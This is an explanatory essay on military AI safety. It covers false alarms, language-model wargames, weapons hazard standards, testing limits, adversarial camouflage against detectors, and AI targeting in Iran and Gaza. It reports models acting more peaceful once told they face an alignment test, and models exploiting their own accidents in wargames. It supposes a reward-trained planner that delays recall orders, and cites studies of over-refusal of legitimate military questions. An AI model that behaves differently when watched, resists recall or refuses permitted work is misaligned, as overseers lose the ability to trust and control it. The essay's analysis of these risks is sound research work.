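Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The false alarm came at a dangerous time, as *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts. President Reagan had announced his "Star Wars" missile shield that spring. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation.

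Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors the warning was a false alarm. He thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war.

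Fear makes a false alarm more convincing. A warning system might never miss an attack but give a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million, about 99 percent of its alarms are false. But if officers in a tense month think the chance is one in a thousand, they should conclude that the same alarm is about 91 percent likely to be real. If they have overestimated the enemy's hostility, they will trust the alarm too much, and an enemy build-up meant to deter them can cause them to overestimate it.

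AI could make such a system more accurate, but Petrov also needed time and a willingness to doubt it. Some evidence suggests that training makes people more willing to doubt. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less likely to trust AI too readily. It also warns that this advantage could disappear if standard procedures require officers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies.

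### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Few people want a chatbot to decide on a nuclear launch, but models could influence the advice leaders get, and they already take part in military exercises. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia in a crisis near Svalbard, against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives.

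An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested models from 2023 that are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models to choose a course of action in a single written scenario.

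| Study | Design | What the researchers varied | How often models used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight invented nations, 14 turns, ten games for each model and scenario | Five models; a neutral start, an invasion or a cyberattack | At most 0.21% of actions by safety-trained models; about 7% by a model without that training |
| Payne | 21 games between two nuclear powers | Three models, their opponents and the type of crisis, with or without a deadline | Tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games |
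| Jensen and colleagues | 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation; about 380,000 answers | Eight models, the country they advised and the wording | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |

The last column looks contradictory partly because the studies count different things. In Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. Because eight nations took hundreds of actions in each game, this comes to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulated fortnight. GPT-4 took none in any scenario. The model without safety training was much worse, and its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All the models escalated at the start, and none reduced tensions significantly over a game. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that the results depend on how they wrote the prompts.

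Payne's games had more room for bluffing. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

Models threatened large-scale nuclear strikes in 76 percent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's action beyond what it had chosen and once because Gemini 3 Flash chose it. Nuclear threats and attacks were poor deterrents, since the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time afterwards. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

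Deadlines seemed to increase escalation a lot. GPT-5.2 typically went no further than nuclear posturing in games without a deadline, but typically went as far as threatening large-scale nuclear strikes when there was one. Payne used different crises for the games with deadlines, though, so other features of those crises may explain part of the difference.

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, got a much calmer result. Their models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute, wrote their own moves and set their own goals. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The analysts ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether escalation comes mainly from the models or from the rules of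 the game. In another of their wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened beforehand, so models may sometimes repeat history when they appear to be reasoning about a crisis.

Training data may be part of the explanation. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that writing on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats credible. A model that learned from those statements could recommend actions the governments were partly bluffing about.

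In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models threatened nuclear attacks far more often than they carried them out. Threats and attacks together made up 8 percent of escalation answers from ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged 31 percent across models when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, although some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by up to 8 percentage points.

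The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a very different recommendation.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a language model's stated willingness to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling them that this was a test of their alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. The models gave less weight to the chance of winning and to public support, but did not clearly give more weight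 to civilian deaths. A model may therefore look more peaceful in an obvious safety test than it would be in use.

The language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models read an account of nine rounds of a worsening crisis and chose the next move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

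These results don't show how often a real president would use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little about people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues did have human answers, and Payne reports that the models in that experiment were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

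Simulations may still help predict which way a change will push people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated participants reproduced the pattern of effects in all three experiments on individuals' hawkishness. They also got the direction right in five of six comparisons involving groups. These results are encouraging for researchers who want to know whether, for example, a deadline makes leaders more aggressive, but they don't show how many leaders would go to war.

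### The defenders' reply

In response to the security dilemma, supporters of deterrence rightly point out that some governments do want their neighbours' land. Restraint might calm a nervous state but tempt a greedy one, and Jervis recognised both possibilities. But nervous and greedy states can buy the same weapons, which can make them hard to tell apart. A peaceful state often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it is peaceful, which is a reasonable risk if its neighbour is nervous but a terrible one if its neighbour is greedy.

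Payne's games offer some support for this reply. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Its opponents learned that they could escalate without much response. When it played an equally restrained copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory. But the game rewarded winning, and a real country might not prefer Claude's victories, most of which involved using nuclear weapons, to GPT-5.2's defeats.

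Defenders can also argue that better warning makes crises safer. More accurate software might have recognised the sunlight that fooled Petrov's satellites, or compared the satellite data with radar more quickly. A government that trusts its warning system has less reason to fire early, and it can wait for better information if it is confident its missiles would survive an attack. This argument seems right for systems that detect launches, but it is less convincing for systems that track an enemy's hidden missiles, because those also make a first strike easier. Faster warning also doesn't help if leaders use the extra minutes to launch sooner.

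### Hotlines, notification and agreed limits

States can also keep their weapons and try to make accidents less likely, through what diplomats call confidence-building measures. The best-known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the US Navy ship Liberty. The US sent aircraft towards the scene and used the hotline to tell Moscow they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have wondered why American warplanes were heading into the war.

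A hotline helps only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even when both ministers are willing, a call takes minutes, which may be too long if automated weapons are exchanging fire in seconds. The other side also has to believe that an accident was an accident. In Payne's games, models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them dangerously unpredictable. If states behave like this, their rivals will find it hard to believe them when they blame a software error.

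Notification means telling other countries about a missile test or exercise before it happens. Norway did this in 1995 before launching a scientific rocket, but the message never reached Russia's radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the Russians realised it was no threat. Notifying other countries of large drone exercises could prevent similar confusion, but the warning would have to reach the people, and perhaps the software, monitoring for attacks.

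States can go further by agreeing to limit the weapons themselves or how they use them. CNAS (2021), a US think tank, notes that the great powers tried to control submarines, poison gas and air-delivered weapons around the start of the twentieth century, with mixed results. After the Cuban missile crisis, the US and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on several kinds of weapon, including missile defences and intermediate-range missiles.

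Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, however, that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced military model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Limits on where states put autonomous weapons, or how many they have, would be easier to check. Inspectors can count drones near a border, but they can't easily tell what the drones will do after someone changes the settings.

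There is little evidence that these measures prevent wars. The 1967 message shows that a hotline can clear up a dangerous ambiguity, and the Norwegian rocket shows how notification can fail, but two cases can't establish how often such measures work. States also tend to sign agreements when relations are already improving, so a calmer decade after a treaty doesn't prove that the treaty caused it. Still, a hotline costs very little and doesn't require anyone to give up weapons, so even people who think Karp is right about fear have little reason to oppose one.

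## Safety as reliability

For most engineers, safety means preventing a weapon from firing by mistake, so that a government never has to explain the accident over a hotline. Engineers can't control whether an enemy is afraid, but they can measure how often a fuze goes off early and redesign it. This sense of safety appeals to them partly because anyone with the test data can check the results, whatever they think of the war.

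### Accepting a risk under MIL-STD-882

US military engineers follow a standard called MIL-STD-882. The current version is edition E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the latest. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people in defence procurement, explains that the standard's process must cover hazards from AI and autonomous weapons. Edition F may follow, since reviewers had found 62 gaps in edition E, according to 2024 slides on the website of NDIA, a US defence industry association.

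Engineers building an armed drone that recognises vehicles would begin by listing hazards, such as the software mistaking a truck from the drone's own army for an enemy truck. (US Patriot missile batteries made this kind of mistake with friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.) They would then rate how bad the result could be and how likely it is. In the 2012 text, a hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is negligible if it could cost less than $100,000 and nobody would miss a day's work. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings together give the level of risk.

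| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If engineers expect a drone to kill a friendly driver sometime in its life, the hazard's severity is catastrophic and its probability is occasional, so the risk is high. Better software might reduce the probability to remote, which lowers the risk to serious. The risk from a hazard that could kill someone never falls below medium unless the engineers eliminate the hazard.

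The standard ranks the ways of reducing a risk much as Guide 51 does, but in finer steps. The first choice is to remove the hazard, for example by using an unarmed drone. Changes that make the accident less likely or less severe come second, followed by devices that interrupt it, such as a receiver that blocks an attack when a friendly transponder answers. Warnings rank fourth, and procedures and training come last. Engineers should avoid relying only on this last group when a hazard could be catastrophic or critical. Telling the operator to check every target is a procedure, so it ranks among the weakest protections.

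Some risk usually remains, and an official must formally accept it before anyone is exposed to it. The greater the risk, the more senior that official must be. For serious and high risks, a representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further reduction. This lets investigators find out who agreed to the risk and what that person knew, although the definition sounds circular.

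Civilians near the target have no such representative, although engineers following the standard are supposed to consider hazards to the public. The standard also defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm, or environmental damage whether intended or not, so the process doesn't cover a strike that kills the people its operators meant to kill.

The standard uses a different matrix for software. Engineers can count how many fuzes in a batch fail, but a program fails in the same way every time the same conditions arise, and nobody may know how often they will. The software matrix therefore pairs severity with how much control the software has. Software that can cause a death on its own needs much more analysis and testing than software that only advises a person.

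### The cost of proof

Some industries also set numerical targets. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the example of safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a protective function may fail when needed. In a drone, that function might be the cut-off that ends an attack when the operator presses a button.

To show that a system meets its target, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The main claim for the drone might be that its cut-off fails less than once in 1,000 uses, in daylight, within 20 kilometres of the operator. Supporting claims would cover the radio link, the software and the operator's training, and each would need test results or analysis to support it. Critics then look for reasons why a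 claim might be false, which specialists call defeaters. For example, nobody may have tested the radio under jamming.

Test results alone become expensive quickly. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want the highest p that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time, so they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

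| Level | Permitted failure rate when called on | Clean trials needed to show the looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the strict end of SIL 4, takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or 82 years at ten trials a day. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

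The trials also have to be independent. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 3,316 images of soldiers, tanks and other vehicles, taken from only 80 videos. Two frames of the same tank a second apart are nearly the same trial. If each video counts as one trial, even a perfect score would only show that the failure rate is below about 4 percent.

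Engineers can reduce the number of trials they need by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million uses. Independence is plausible for a mechanical lock and a radio command, but much less so for two neural networks trained on the same pictures, because a truck that confuses one may well confuse the other.

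Simulation is another way to test reliability, because a computer can simulate 300,000 missions overnight. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wants more of it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says live tests across all combat scenarios are "simply not feasible". But it calls for testers to keep comparing simulations with physical tests, since a clean run in a simulator doesn't prove that the drone is safe in real use.

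### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the system. This is reasonable for an airbag, but the assumption fails in war in several ways.

The simplest reason a military AI system becomes unreliable is that its surroundings change. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that AI performance can drop sharply in conditions unlike its training data, even when a person would find the difference trivial. Testing can make this worse. If engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but keep adjusting it until it works on a European test range, it may get worse at recognising targets in the tropics, and they may not notice until it is deployed there.

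Liezenga and colleagues, from a group of European defence companies and institutes, measured how well ordinary detection software works on military scenes. They tested eight families of detectors, trained mostly on everyday photographs, on footage from a French military site and of snowy scenes in Norway. None of the footage was public, so no detector could have been trained on it. The scoring was lenient in that a civilian van and a T-72 tank both counted as a "vehicle". Even so, the best detector scored only about 30 percent on average precision, a measure that reflects both missed objects and false alarms and is not the percentage of answers that were right. All the detectors performed poorly on small objects seen from the air.

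Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved scores on aerial images but lowered them on images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that a capable system still needs training on military images. Since an army would normally provide that training, their figures are probably a poor guide to how weapons in service perform. They are better evidence that a good general-purpose detector would not do well in war without it.

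Engineers can fix some of these weaknesses if they know what to expect. Armies have few photographs of camouflaged vehicles for training detectors, so Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used image generators to paint camouflage onto 360 training pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. On real photographs, the detector's score rose by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 points for vehicles under netting.

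Multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, was harder. The generators' training data contained few examples of it, and the gain was only 4.4 points even after extra training on 14 pairs of images. The test photographs were also close-ups in which the vehicles were fairly visible, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. Still, the experiment shows that a simple fix can recover a lot of performance when engineers know how the enemy hides.

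Random trials, however many are run, do not protect a system against an enemy who searches for the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a detector misses one vehicle in 1,000 on the test range because it fails only on one unusual paint pattern. An opponent who discovers the pattern will paint it on every vehicle, and the failure rate will rise from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

Researchers can already compute such patterns. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), experimenters covered a 1:18 scale model of a car with printed film and fooled detectors in 66 to 73 percent of attempts, depending on the detector type, which was about 10 percent less than in their simulator. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its patterns cut detection scores by at least 47.1 percent on detectors not used to design them.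 An enemy may therefore not need a copy of the software it wants to fool. However, both teams attacked ordinary detectors of civilian vehicles, and a weapon that also uses radar or heat would be harder to fool with paint.

Software updates also cause a problem, because a clean test record covers only the version tested. If the developer replaces the model every month, testers must either repeat their 3,000 trials each time or argue that the old results still apply. The detectors that improved from the air but got worse from the ground show why that argument can fail. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, recommends measuring throughout development, especially behaviour that emerges only when the parts work together and whether operators trust the system about as much as it deserves. That should catch some problems earlier, but it doesn't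 reduce the number of trials needed to support a claim of a very low failure rate.

### A reliable weapon can be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has long argued that safety and reliability are different properties. A weapon that hits every target it is given is reliable even if one of those targets is an ambulance, and a weapon that never fires is unreliable but harms nobody.

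Leveson argues that accidents often happen even when every component works as specified, because the components and the people using them interact in ways nobody planned for. The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 fits this view well, because the mix-up over track numbers arose between the captain and a computer that was working as designed. A hazard analysis that included the captain and his habits might have saved the passengers, but even a much more reliable radar would not have.

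Safety and reliability overlap more for weapons than the example of the silent gun suggests. The frigate Stark never fired in its own defence, and 37 sailors died. An unreliable air-defence system endangers the crew that depends on it, so engineers who work on military systems have good reason to treat unreliability as a danger.

Language models have made the conflict obvious, because AI companies train them to refuse dangerous requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) presents a test of legitimate military questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Among 31 public models and three military ones, the worst refused 98.2 percent of the questions outright, and others gave evasive answers up to 21.3 percent of the time. Refusing to discuss explosives may protect the public from someone with bad intentions, but it denies help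 to an army engineer trying to clear a road.

By contrast, no model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested 20 models on military law and rules of engagement. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent. Refusals were probably rare because questions about law look less like harmful requests than questions about weapons do. The few refusals still matter because they tended to concern serious subjects, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

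The best models scored 95.4 percent, getting about one answer in 22 wrong. If answering an exam question were a protective function, that error rate would put them in SIL 1, the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because officers also get exam questions wrong, and none of the models is newer than 2025. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model gives good legal advice to a tired officer who has described the situation badly.

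### Fewer testers

The Pentagon has shrunk the office that independently checks the reliability of military systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the changes on 27 May 2025 in a Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), in which he blamed redundant and non-essential work for slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and expected to save $300 million a year.

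The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but it was overseeing far fewer weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, counts 173 programmes on the office's oversight list in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or lost their funding, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to watch, including some in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the armed services could use a fast-track procurement route to avoid legally required tests. Military Times reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route in February 2026.

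Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. A soldier who has no defence against drones because the paperwork isn't finished is not safe in any useful sense. GAO found no case of a weapon reaching troops with a defect that the smaller office had missed, but an office with fewer testers will find fewer defects, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence. *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E* reports that some former officials see promise in the cuts because so many other layers of testing exist, while others fear that lost expertise would bring back the waste and failure the office was set up to prevent.

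The office has been careful in public. Its annual report supports faster delivery. It proposes using data from contractors' own tests and from early use in the field, and reducing or even removing the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This would save time and provide more trials, and under the 3/n rule, more trials without a failure support a stronger claim of reliability. It would also make the office depend more on data from companies that want to sell the weapon. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* says that measuring the performance and risk of AI systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis. The office also plans to study the whole department's testing workforce to understand the effect of recent cuts and find where expertise is missing, though the study might have been more useful before the cuts.

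### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, think the main problem is that AI developers have replaced safety engineering with a different practice that they also call "safety". Safety engineers ask how a particular system could hurt someone in a particular use, while AI companies more often ask what a model can do in general and whether it is "aligned", meaning that it pursues the goals people intend.

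Khlaaf and Myers West compare general tests of AI models to certifying "vehicles" as a single category. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and they would not accept a car's test results as evidence that a helicopter can fly. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify targets.

They also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". Traditionally, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, risk analysts turn this into a threshold, and engineers then write a safety case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety case to help set the threshold itself. In other commitments, companies promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how small the chance must be. An official who sees familiar safety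 terms may assume that the usual analysis has been done.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their account of who should decide which risks are acceptable from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure risks, while elected representatives and regulators decide which ones are acceptable, taking account of public attitudes. He thought it was a sign of autocracy when experts also made that decision. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life.

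An AI company that decides what counts as safe enough for a military model has taken over the second job as well as the first. Khlaaf and Myers West blame the supposed arms race with China for making this seem necessary. They point out that Starr developed his approach during an actual nuclear arms race.

Their criticism of general tests seems right, and the results from target recognition support it. Their history is less convincing. Under MIL-STD-882, a Pentagon official accepts the risk, often based on documents the public never sees. Unlike an AI company, that official answers to an elected government, but the process involves little public deliberation. Starr's limit for nuclear power was also a technologist's suggestion, although he left the decision to others.

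Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard for AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on average accuracy. But a commander choosing between software and an exhausted analyst still has to compare them, and the comparison should include which one causes more harm.

AI developers have a better answer than the arms race, which is that traditional hazard analysis is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Engineers analyzing a brake list its functions and ask what happens if each one fails, comes late or operates at the wrong moment. A general-purpose model has no complete list of functions, and a system that pursues goals may take steps that nobody anticipated. Suppose an AI planner is trained with rewards for keeping drones over the battlefield. It might learn to delay recall orders because they lower its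 score. The hazard would then come from the goal the planner had learned, even though no part had broken.

Ordinary trials may also miss such a hazard if the system behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, as the models in Chupilkin's war experiment did. Even 3,000 clean trials may then reveal very little about the next mission. Researchers therefore have good reason to study a model's capabilities and inclinations before anyone knows which army will use it or for what.

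Khlaaf and Myers West regard many of these dangers as speculative and impossible to verify. Yet they also write that safety includes preventing harm "due to the system intent itself", and under MIL-STD-882 any potential condition that could lead to an accidental death is a hazard. An engineer could therefore enter "the planner delays recall orders" in the drone's hazard log, next to the faulty fuze. Nobody could reliably estimate its probability, but the standard doesn't require one for software. It would require the most thorough checks if the planner could act alone and fewer if it only advised a person. Alignment tests could then serve as evidence in the planner's safety case, and an official would still have to formally accept the remaining risk.

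## Safety as harm prevention

A hazard log can include a planner that delays recall orders, but it has no obvious place for a missile that flies exactly where its operators sent it and hits a school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials who have described the investigation blame old target data, among other things, but not the missiles.

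People who understand safety as harm prevention call a system unsafe if it kills or injures the wrong people, even when every part works as specified. For them, the system includes the target database, the people who check it and the rules those people follow. By this definition, the missile strike that harmed families in Minab was unsafe even though the missile's guidance was accurate. Investigators can try to count the dead, but it is harder to agree on who the wrong people are.

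### The legal duties

The law of armed conflict provides the most widely accepted standard for harm prevention. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, sets out duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but most lawyers think these duties bind every state. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists all three among the rules that US forces follow.

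Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. A school is a civilian object unless the enemy uses it for military purposes, and attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must assume the person is one. After the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran fires missiles from schools and hospitals. But experts cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that a school does not become a target because it is next to a base, or even inside one.

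The rule of proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it includes no formula for comparing the two. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city might justify a strike likely to kill three civilians next door, while killing one army clerk probably wouldn't. Lawyers judge the commander by what he could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike that kills far more civilians than expected may still have been lawful. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of the target depends on the commander's plan.

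Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence at Minab breached this duty. An attacker can breach it without meaning to hit a school. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an outdoor play area at the site appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, which strongly suggests that a better check was feasible.

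Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine, when they study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim a weapon at a specific military target. The treaty doesn't prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results. The US is not bound by Article 36 but reviews weapons under its own policy.

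AI makes legal reviews of weapons harder. An update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it, just as it can make old test results irrelevant. A program that only recommends targets may not be reviewed at all, because lawyers disagree about whether it counts as a means or method of warfare. Yet a bad recommendation from Maven, for example, could send a missile to the wrong building.

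A state can fulfil all these duties and still kill many civilians. If 400 lawful strikes each kill one bystander, and no single death is excessive compared with what the strike achieves, all 400 deaths are lawful. Proportionality applies to each attack, so nobody has to judge whether the total is excessive.

### More accurate strikes, and more of them

Supporters of military AI argue that it can prevent many of these deaths by recognising targets more accurately and noticing civilians whom a tired analyst would miss. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre has tried this. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre used Maven to develop a tool that shows commanders more of a target's civilian surroundings, and a defence official said it gave civilians a "better layer of protection". In an Army exercise,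 the centre's AI assistant cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 percent, but that figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were right or whether anyone acted on them.

Critics reply that an army with a faster way to find targets will attack more of them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

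Both sides can be right about the same war, because AI can reduce the average number of civilians killed per strike while the total rises. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes and hits the wrong target 10 percent of the time. A wrong strike kills five civilians on average and a correct one kills one. If AI halves the error rate and the force makes 400 strikes, civilian deaths per strike fall from 1.4 to 1.2, but total civilian deaths rise from 140 to 480.

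| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 400 |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 10 | 20 |
| Civilian deaths at wrong targets | 50 | 100 |
| Civilian deaths at correct targets | 90 | 380 |
| All civilian deaths | 140 | 480 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Each strike has become safer, but more than three times as many civilians die. With AI, the force could make only about 116 strikes before it killed more civilians than it did without AI. Better identification can't solve this, because most of the deaths now come from correct strikes. Even with no errors, 400 strikes would kill 400 civilians. To keep the total at 140 with a 5 percent error rate, AI would also have to cut deaths per correct strike from 1 to about 0.1.

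A defender of AI could object that the two columns describe different campaigns, since the second force destroyed 380 real targets and the first only 90. If winning the war required destroying 380 targets, the first force would need about 422 strikes and would kill about 591 civilians, so AI would save more than 100 lives. The disagreement is largely about whether commanders work through a fixed list of targets or add to it whenever they have the capacity.

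The evidence so far suggests that target lists grow when militaries use AI. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after a month. A larger assault might still save lives if it ended the war sooner, but nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. One war can't settle the question. The US might have bombed Iran heavily without AI, though probably not with so few people choosing targets.

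### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, made AI-supported targeting a public controversy. The Israeli army has acknowledged using the Gospel, a system that recommends targets such as buildings, and says that analysts check its recommendations. Earlier in 2023, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, told the news site Ynet that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new machine had produced 100 in a day during the much smaller war of 2021.

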